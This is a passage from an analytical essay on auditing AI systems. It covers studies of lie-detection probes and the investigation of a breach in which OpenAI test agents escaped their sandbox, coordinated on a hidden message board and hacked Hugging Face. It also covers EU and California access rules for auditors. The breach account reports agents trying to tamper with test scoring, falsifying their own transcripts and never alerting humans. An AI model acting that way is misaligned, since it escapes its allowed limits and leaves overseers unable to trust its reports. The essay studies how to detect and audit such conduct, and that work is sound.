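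On average, extra data did not fully make up for less access. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But how much extra data helped varied widely between models. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.86, about the same as 100 transcripts with the hidden layer (0.85). For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers reached only 0.88, against 0.98 for 100 transcripts with one. A regulator who relied on the Mistral results to decide how much data could replace access would leave an auditor of Qwen badly equipped.

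The extra transcripts were also less informative than one might expect from their number. Each model had about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement, so most of the later transcripts repeated statements the probe had already seen. Transcripts about new subjects might have been a better substitute for access.

### Lies of a different kind

An auditor can easily collect lies by telling a model to lie, but usually wants to detect lies that nobody asked for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lie from the same collection. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question differently from how it did when no harm was mentioned. In the third, it reversed its usual description of itself, for instance calling itself selfish instead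 of supportive.

With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had trained on and only 0.67 on the new kinds. The second figure is an average over eleven combinations of model and lie, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.87.

Detectors with more access performed worse on the multiple-choice lies in these averages for 3,000 transcripts. Gemma is missing because it produced too few such lies.

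| Audited model | Text only | Text and word probabilities | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Mistral | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The drop was clear for Llama and Mistral, where it made an already poor detector useless, but it was not statistically significant for Qwen. Full access still beat text alone for all three models, on this kind of lie and on the other two. The result is therefore no reason for developers to limit auditors to text. It suggests that a probe with word probabilities can sometimes do better than one that also reads the hidden layers.

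Even that may be partly an artefact, because the multiple-choice replies were single letters and a model may change its letter because it is unsure rather than lying. Word probabilities reflect how unsure a model is, so they could predict a changed letter without detecting a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports errors in the labels of the harm-related part of Liars' Bench, which is another reason for caution.

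More data also often worsened performance on new lies. As the number of transcripts rose from 100 to 3,000, probes with hidden layers scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher on familiar lies but 0.015 to 0.028 lower on new ones. Most of the loss came after about 560 transcripts. Performance fell in seven of the eleven combinations and rose in four, by as much as 0.07 for Gemma's false descriptions of itself. Probes without hidden layers improved slightly on new lies with more data.

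Other researchers have found the same weakness in lie detectors, though they did not vary the detectors' access. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that a model was instructed to tell, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a secret belief and deny it. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were instructed to lie, but 0.50 (chance) to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

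### Overfitting and overload

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes overfitted, meaning they learned details of their training examples that don't hold elsewhere. More access makes overfitting easier because it gives a probe more details to fit.

Suppose an auditor has ten transcripts, five honest and five dishonest, and looks for any yes-or-no feature that separates them. A random feature unrelated to lying has a 1 in 512 chance of separating them perfectly. The probes received 8 numbers summarising the word probabilities and 256 from each hidden layer. With 8 random features, the chance that at least one separates the transcripts perfectly is under 2 per cent, and with 256 it is about 39 per cent.

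More data normally prevents this kind of mistake. With 20 transcripts, the chance that any of the 256 random features separates them falls to about 1 in 2,000. But more data did not help the probes detect new kinds of lie, and larger probes detected them slightly better, even though a larger probe can memorise more. The probes also did very well on statements they had not seen before, so they had evidently learned something general about instructed lies and not just memorised examples.

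Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test but fails in harder conditions. In the lie-detection task, every lie followed an instruction to deceive. The probe was not given this instruction, but the model's activations may carry traces of it. A probe could do well by detecting those traces, and more transcripts of the same kind would only confirm the rule. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) offers direct evidence for this explanation, because its probes detected that a model was under deceptive instructions even when the answer happened to be correct.

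Training probes on more varied examples can help them generalise. In the same experiments, adding four writing styles to the training data helped probes handle styles they had not seen. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehoods and found that the probes kept improving in an unfamiliar setting as the training data grew.

Overfitting resembles human overload in that more information can make judgements of new cases worse. But an overloaded person cannot read or weigh everything, while a probe processes all its inputs every time. The probe's errors originate in training, which sets how much weight it gives each input. Correcting them therefore requires better training, whereas an overloaded person may only need a shorter file. A closer human parallel to overfitting is the group of licensed nuclear operators who misapplied knowledge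 of their own plant to a simulated one.

Neither problem justifies discarding information. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, studied cases where a simple rule beats a statistical model that uses every cue. When they predicted house prices from 20 training examples, a rule that relied on the single best cue beat ordinary regression, but with 100 examples regression won. They also used 20 datasets to test models between a simple rule and regression. The best model in every case kept all the cues but reduced their weight. They argue that a reasoner with suitable prior expectations never gains by ignoring information, which agrees with Good's theorem.

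An auditor with full access still has the word probabilities, and can use the simpler probe if it works better on a new kind of lie. But to know which probe to trust, the auditor needs test cases that have known answers and are unlike the training cases.

### What the probes can't show

Unlike a human auditor, a probe does not choose its next question, interview staff or read a safety report. Goyal and colleagues did not vary documents, logs or the length of the audit, although they say their method could be extended to these. Their results therefore don't show whether a large file would distract a human auditor. The researchers also didn't measure whether the probes' stated probabilities were accurate, so the study doesn't show whether access made the probes overconfident.

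Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs and made-up data. The fairness and swapped-answer results follow fairly directly from the definitions of those tasks, so they are believable but less surprising. A large model may treat people unfairly only in rare situations, and finding those situations differs from estimating an average.

The curves also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test performance, which a real auditor couldn't do without already knowing the answers. For small probes that read only the text of Mistral's replies, the average of the 64 runs was 0.78 and the best was 0.81. Scores close to 1 have less room to improve, so using the best run slightly understates the benefit of access. For Mistral, full access added 0.21 to the average run but 0.19 to the best one. The tables above use averages.

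A detector with a very high AUROC can still give an auditor mostly false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57 per cent of the deceptive cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 19 per cent at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent. If the 57 and 2 per cent rates held for 10,000 replies, 100 of them lies, the auditor would get about 255 alarms, of which only 57 would be real.

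### Trading access for other resources

Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. If a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals, an auditor could ask for more queries or transcripts instead. Cen and Alur argued earlier that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. The study by Goyal and colleagues, which shares an author with that work, offers a way to estimate what more access would add.

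Specifying access, data and computing power is sensible, since an auditor who may ask only ten questions gains little from generous access. A requirement based on one audited model may also be wrong for another, as the results for Mistral and Qwen show.

Trading one resource for another is riskier, because the exchange rate between them applies only to the fault tested. Going by the first task's results, an auditor measuring a fairness gap could accept more queries in place of access to internals and lose almost nothing. But that estimate assumes that the answers are genuine, and in the second task a probe with access only to outputs never detected a swapped answer, however many queries it used. Before agreeing to the trade, the auditor would need another way to check the answers, such as sending some of the same queries through an ordinary customer account.

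## Outside reviews of AI developers: the Hugging Face breach and METR's report reviews

Unlike experimenters, reviewers of a real AI company have no known correct answers to check judgements against, and they mostly see what the company agrees to show them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, worked together through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour and published an unusually detailed account of what they received, how they searched it and what they lacked.

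### Three investigators and seven questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR. Redwood also published the report on its own website, with a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), so the two organisations' publications present a single set of findings.

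OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on the same day. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models did inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, but OpenAI commented on several drafts of their report and drew on their work for its own. The two reports are therefore not fully independent evidence where they agree.

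The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in an outline that METR published the day before the agreement.

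The agreement left out other parts of that outline: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR considered the central questions to be what the agents' motives were and how training had produced them. Of these, the investigators could study only the motives. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done and how good the company's own investigation was.

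Sources differ on the period investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary give 7 to 13 July, while the full report gives 26 June to 13 July. The longer period is the formal one, but almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the outline of the terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some figures and details about the main model's training. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of what was missing. They reported no such removal.

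The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. This is a good reason to suspect that the report left things out, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI's models.

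### How the file grew

The investigators had the message board's records and transcripts from individual agents. The records contained 1.2 million entries, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts recorded what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data and talk to its researchers. Over the three visits, the number of transcripts rose from about 80 to about 1,300.

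| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The order of events, the agents' large joint projects, and the falsification of some records |

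On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the author for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified the author for six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

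The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data and let the report state the gap, because collecting the rest would take much longer. After the coverage test, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited the investigators back. The measurement probably helped, because a report based on 30 per cent of the activity is harder to publish than one with a general warning about missing data.

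OpenAI also changed how it selected the transcripts. It had chosen the 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, so it could have missed agents who were involved in other ways. For the larger set, it included every transcript from the relevant test and week that mentioned the main message board. The investigators then repeated their coverage test and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. With one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent. Many transcripts also had small gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

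The larger file corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. During the first two visits, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, referred to a stage of a project. On the third, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look as though they had run different commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such falsifications.

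More disclosure therefore came with a better verdict, but a search aimed specifically at falsification may have helped as much as the additional transcripts. If the earlier 285 transcripts had the same share of falsified records as the final set, about 20 of them would already have contained the evidence. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. The investigators noticed it when they followed up that search, and only then wrote the new one.

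By the third visit, the investigators also had more time, and OpenAI had let them process text ten times as fast. No second team worked from the smaller file for the same six days, so we can't separate the effect of more evidence from the effects of time and practice. The investigators assessed one case repeatedly as their information grew, as Oskamp's judges did, but they had a measurement of their coverage to justify greater confidence, which his judges lacked.

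### An AI system reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million each, one person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 72 years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, in roughly these steps:

1. Simple text patterns sorted the board's messages into types, such as questions, results and pieces of files.
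2. A language model went through every transcript 12 times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. It picked out the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. For each behaviour, an AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, then wrote up what it found.
4. The investigators read the write-ups and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

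The AI agents that read the transcripts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so part of the overload moved from the transcripts to the summaries. The investigators had too little time to make much use of the write-ups on joint projects and team structures, or of the final one on evading security checks.

The summaries also contained errors. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these mistakes and expect that others remain. They believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but no human team could have covered the same evidence in six days.

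More worryingly, the AI readers tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, since other agents had approved the change.

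Both readers probably ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis. This publicly available OpenAI model also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. The two readings could also share a bias, so the second was a weak check on the first. Commenters on LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used models from other companies. A model with publicly available weights could in principle have run on OpenAI's own computers, without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

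The investigators could partly check the AI readers against known cases. The search for falsified records missed the agent that had started the main message board, although the investigators knew from its transcript that it had falsified an entry. The figure of 96 is therefore a minimum. Liu and Liu recommend a similar check using a deliberately altered file.

In other parts of the work, the investigators could measure their errors directly. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from clock readings that the agents had happened to see. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, although estimates could be hours out where clock readings were sparse. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. These took almost no time to read, and they supported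 the whole timeline because the investigators' estimates for those actions were accurate to within a few minutes.

### How firmly the evidence supports the findings

The table sets out the main findings and the evidence for each.

| Finding | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Message-board records and a search of all transcripts | A few agents may be missing |
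| Most wanted to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal answers | AI labels of the reasons that 100 agents wrote down | The investigators did not check the labels in detail |
| Agents often knew that the attack was outside their task | AI review of 10 to 30 transcripts, with quotations from several | The sample was small |
| Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts | A search of all transcripts and follow-up checks | Subtle falsification may have gone unnoticed |
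| Agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people | Searches of all transcripts | A few serious cases could have escaped the search |
| No agent that considered alerting a human did so | A search of all transcripts, which found three to six such agents | The search depended on AI readers |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Earlier accounts put more emphasis on the search for solutions. The Decoder summarised OpenAI's first statement as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents looking for solutions and related material. The difference matters because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that plans to tamper with the marking.

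This conclusion depended on the agents' written reasoning, which was not public. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the AI reader found an interest in the scoring system in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the first to be the main motive for about 60 agents and the second for about 30. Most agents therefore had both motives, and the ranking depends on how the AI reader weighed them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its actions.

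The count of agents that joined the attack is more reliable. The attack involved more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. Misclassifying a few dozen agents would not change the conclusion that nearly all took part.

### What limited the verdict most

The investigators had a lot of evidence and too little time, which mostly left gaps in the detail. For example, they don't know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, or how one of the agents' last experiments on the scoring system ended. Better answers would be useful but would probably not change the main account of what happened.

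The investigators' lack of access to the main model was a greater obstacle to explaining why the attack happened. They could read what the model had done but couldn't give it new tasks. The model, an internal OpenAI research model, powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

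This matters most for OpenAI's question about whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues argue that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible because the agents that started looking usually had such tasks. But Wijk and colleagues could not test the explanation by giving the same model only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated. They also could not determine whether training had made the agents so willing to help one another. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations, but the agreement excluded that subject.

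The scope kept the investigators from judging OpenAI itself. The company's report describes several earlier warning signs:

| Date | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in shared software |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
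| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of the shared software |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity that leads it to the Hugging Face attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI did not conceal this history, but Wijk and colleagues could not assess whether its account was complete or whether its staff had acted reasonably.

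The investigators also had to accept OpenAI's word about some missing evidence. When OpenAI replaced the shared software on 6 July, it erased the messages on the earlier board. The investigators received one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI assured them that nothing critical to the incident had happened in the gap. They could not confirm this from the larger file they received in August, because it covered a later period.

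The investigators' difficulties give little reason to disclose less information to them. They could draw no confident conclusions from the original 80 transcripts. The volume of material was a problem because they had few people, little time and only unreliable AI readers available. More investigators, more days and a second kind of AI model would have addressed those problems without removing evidence.

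### Assurances and reviews before the breach

METR had relied on a developer's assurances before. In August 2025 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, spreading copies of itself or sabotaging its developer. METR based this conclusion partly on tests of how well the model could carry out long tasks, but pointed out that the results would be too reassuring if OpenAI had trained the model to do badly on them or to write only innocent-sounding reasoning.

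METR therefore asked OpenAI for assurances on a checklist of such points. OpenAI's answers, together with access to the model's reasoning, gave METR more confidence in its conclusion than the tests alone could have. A truthful answer about how a company trained a model's reasoning is short, but it determines whether thousands of pages of that reasoning can be trusted. It is also hard for an outsider to verify. METR's conclusion about GPT-5 therefore depended partly on what OpenAI had told it, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text.

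When METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, it evaluates an argument that Anthropic has already completed. In the first report, from 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' or users' interests in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with the overall assessment but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

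This kind of review can expose a weak step in the argument that someone who read only the conclusion would miss. But the reviewer knows the developer's conclusion from the start, as the FBI's verifiers knew their colleague's in the Mayfield case. METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument, so it did more than endorse the conclusion. Its agreement on the overall risk is harder to interpret, because nobody asked a separate team to estimate the risk from the same evidence before reading Anthropic's conclusion.

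The Hugging Face investigators came closer to that arrangement, since they wrote their findings without seeing OpenAI's report. But they did talk to nine OpenAI researchers, some of whom pointed out passages they considered important. None of these reviews had a second team judge the same case with more or less evidence, so they can't show how much each verdict depended on the evidence and how much on the reviewers.

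## Access rights and disclosure duties for AI auditors

OpenAI and three investigators negotiated the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, and another company could have offered less access. Researchers and legislators have proposed replacing such deals with fixed rights for auditors. Their proposals differ in how much an auditor may see and who chooses the material.

### The case for deep access

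While lobbying the European Union on its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that testing from outside can't support a rigorous audit. A system accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour, because ordinary test questions don't set it off.

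An outside tester also sees the system only as a whole. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter. An auditor with fuller access can test the model alone, or train it further to look for harmful abilities it doesn't normally show.

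Some tests are impossible without access, but auditors who receive more access don't necessarily reach better verdicts, and the agents in AuditBench often didn't. Casper and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with both points, since they want auditors to disclose what access they had and to get more access for audits that are meant to be more searching.

Brundage and colleagues extend the argument from the model to the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company may control its main product well but not an internal research model. Engineers may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage in a program that takes many steps by itself. A company with excellent security on its public service may guard the model's weights poorly.

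They therefore propose that auditors get deep, secure and timely access, in proportion to the risk and to the confidence the audit is supposed to provide. Timely access includes enough days for the work, prompt answers to follow-up questions, and new documents after important changes. The proposal has four assurance levels, each adding to the material available at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main material added | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
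|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with raw scores and chain of thought; control over safety filters; signed statements; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months or more | Some internal values; samples of training logs and data; computing records; safety cases; past incidents; records of decisions; wider interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
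| 3. High | Several years | Weights; all training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine any process | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

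The full list of material also includes earlier compliance reviews, user complaints, and letters from outside researchers who raised concerns. The complaints and letters are useful because the company didn't write them, so they may point to a problem that its own account leaves out.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for developers of the most capable systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

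Under the proposal, auditors at higher levels get more time and staff as well as more material, and from the second level up they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. But the levels are based on reasoning and on practice in other industries. Nobody has tested them by giving the same company to auditors at two levels and checking which of them were right more often. The public is supposed to use the levels to judge how confident to be in a verdict, so the levels would mislead people if extra material made auditors more confident without making them more accurate, as it did with Slovic's handicappers.

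### Secrets, security and privacy

Developers put their objections on record while experts were drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that describing every stage of training, or how a model's design departs from standard practice, could reveal trade secrets. It also opposes "non-restrictive" access for external evaluators and favours letting companies rely on outside research after release and on bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

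Two further objections in the paper concern the quality of judgement. The first is that readers may misinterpret figures that companies have no standard way of calculating, such as the computing power a model uses in operation. The second is that safety staff will spend their time writing redundant documents if developers have to report on their compliance every six months. The research on bulky files gives some support to both objections, but they are reasons to ask for different documents, not to deny auditors access to the model.

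Security is a stronger objection, because a stolen model can't be recalled. But Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model, including further training, without being able to copy its parameters. This permits every testing technique in their comparison that full access does.

Other protections are physical or legal. Auditors can work in the company's offices or on monitored computers, and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute with software from OpenMined. The trial used secure hardware to protect both the model and the evaluators' tests, but only on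 small systems that were not in commercial use, and nobody has yet shown that this works at full scale.

Restricting auditors to queries doesn't remove the risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use query access to extract training data or to train a cheaper model that imitates the original. A fair comparison therefore weighs the extra risk from deeper access against the faults the auditor would otherwise miss, both of which depend on the precautions taken.

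Privacy is a problem mainly when an auditor needs records about real people. Zaccour and colleagues discuss several ways to protect these records, which affect an audit differently. A company can add random noise to summary figures, which usually does little harm because one person hardly changes a total. It can also generate artificial records that resemble the real ones, but these may leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities, and a fairness audit needs to find out how the system treats those people. If only vetted auditors will see the data, removing names and unnecessary details may be enough, provided the company doesn't remove too much. The company could test its method beforehand by measuring how much the protected data change a result it can calculate from the originals.

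### What the rules let auditors see

The strongest right of access belongs to a regulator. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model either when the developer's documents were not enough to establish whether it had complied with the law, or when the office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

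The EU AI Office normally requests documents before it tests anything. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these requests as the foundation of enforcement, since a developer that sends incomplete or misleading information faces a fine. Starting with documents also helps the office decide what to test, so it doesn't have to demand everything at once.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which entered into force in August, lets the Commission decide which parts of a model it needs to access, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can set a minimum connection speed, so the developer can't grant access but make it too slow for practical testing. It can also require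 the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder to train the model to pass their tests.

Private auditors have no such power. Their nearest equivalent is the code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. These evaluators should get adequate access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, the results of earlier evaluations, computing power and engineering support.

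The developer appoints the evaluator and decides how much access is appropriate, and the code contains no procedure for an evaluator who thinks the access is too limited. Developers may go without external evaluators if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

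The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, far more than Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code also forbids developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved in them. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require an external audit, so evaluators receive only what the developer agrees to provide.

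| Rule | Who chooses the information | Right to ask for more | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, evaluation powers | The Commission | Yes, with fines for refusal | The Commission sets a deadline for granting access; there is none for finishing the evaluation | No duty in these provisions to publish the findings |
| EU code of practice | The developer, guided by a list | None stated | 20 business days as an example | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk, with sensitive parts removed |
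| SB 53 | The developer | None | None set for outside evaluators | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Goyal and colleagues, this duty did not apply to the Hugging Face breach, because the law limits "critical safety incident" to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an evaluation. Such a narrow definition can leave outsiders unaware that there is anything to investigate. Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

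These rules seldom combine a broad right of access with a duty to tell the public what the auditor saw. The Commission can inspect almost anything but doesn't have to publish what it finds. Under SB 53, the public learns that outsiders took part, which is of limited use without knowing whether they had a week of queries or a month with the weights. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in the US Congress would require audits of frontier companies. The value of these bills will depend on how much access they give auditors and how much they require to be disclosed about it.

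### Evaluators inside the company

Even with a right of access, an auditor is usually unfamiliar with the developer and has limited time. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

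Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Access already follows a similar pattern. Vadlamani and colleagues write that a company's own teams typically see everything, trusted third parties see some of the internals, and outside researchers and campaigners can only query the finished product.

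Working inside a company could reduce several of the problems that extra information causes. Embedded evaluators can read documents as they appear instead of working through years of records in six days. They learn what the company's jargon means. Like weather forecasters, they may also find out whether their judgements were right. These advantages are inferred from other fields, since nobody has compared embedded and visiting evaluators on the same case.

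The main danger is that evaluators come to see the company as its staff do. If they hear from staff every day that the system is safe anyway, as people believed of the Nimrod aircraft, they may stop questioning it. Evaluators who want to keep their place also have a reason to soften their criticism. Even the Hugging Face investigators, who stayed only six days, acknowledged a similar pressure.

An embedded evaluator would have roughly the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for their third level. At that level they also want stricter independence, including payment from a source other than the audited company. They recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditing firm. They note that rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's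 fees. That limit may be too strict for frontier AI, which has few clients, but an evaluator who spends all year at one developer could easily get nearly all their fees from it.

European rules already require the Commission, when it chooses an expert, to consider any contracts between the expert and a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The code of practice defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An embedded evaluator on the developer's payroll would not meet that definition. One with outside funding might, but could still depend on the developer for office space and system access.

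A developer could use both embedded and visiting evaluators. The embedded team would know where the important records are and could tell the visitors what to ask for. The visitors would form their own view of those records before hearing the embedded team's opinion. Rotating evaluators regularly would also help, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. The arrangement would be much weaker if the developer could end it whenever it disliked a finding, so the contract should fix the term and let evaluators state publicly why they left.

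### Designs for a better judgement

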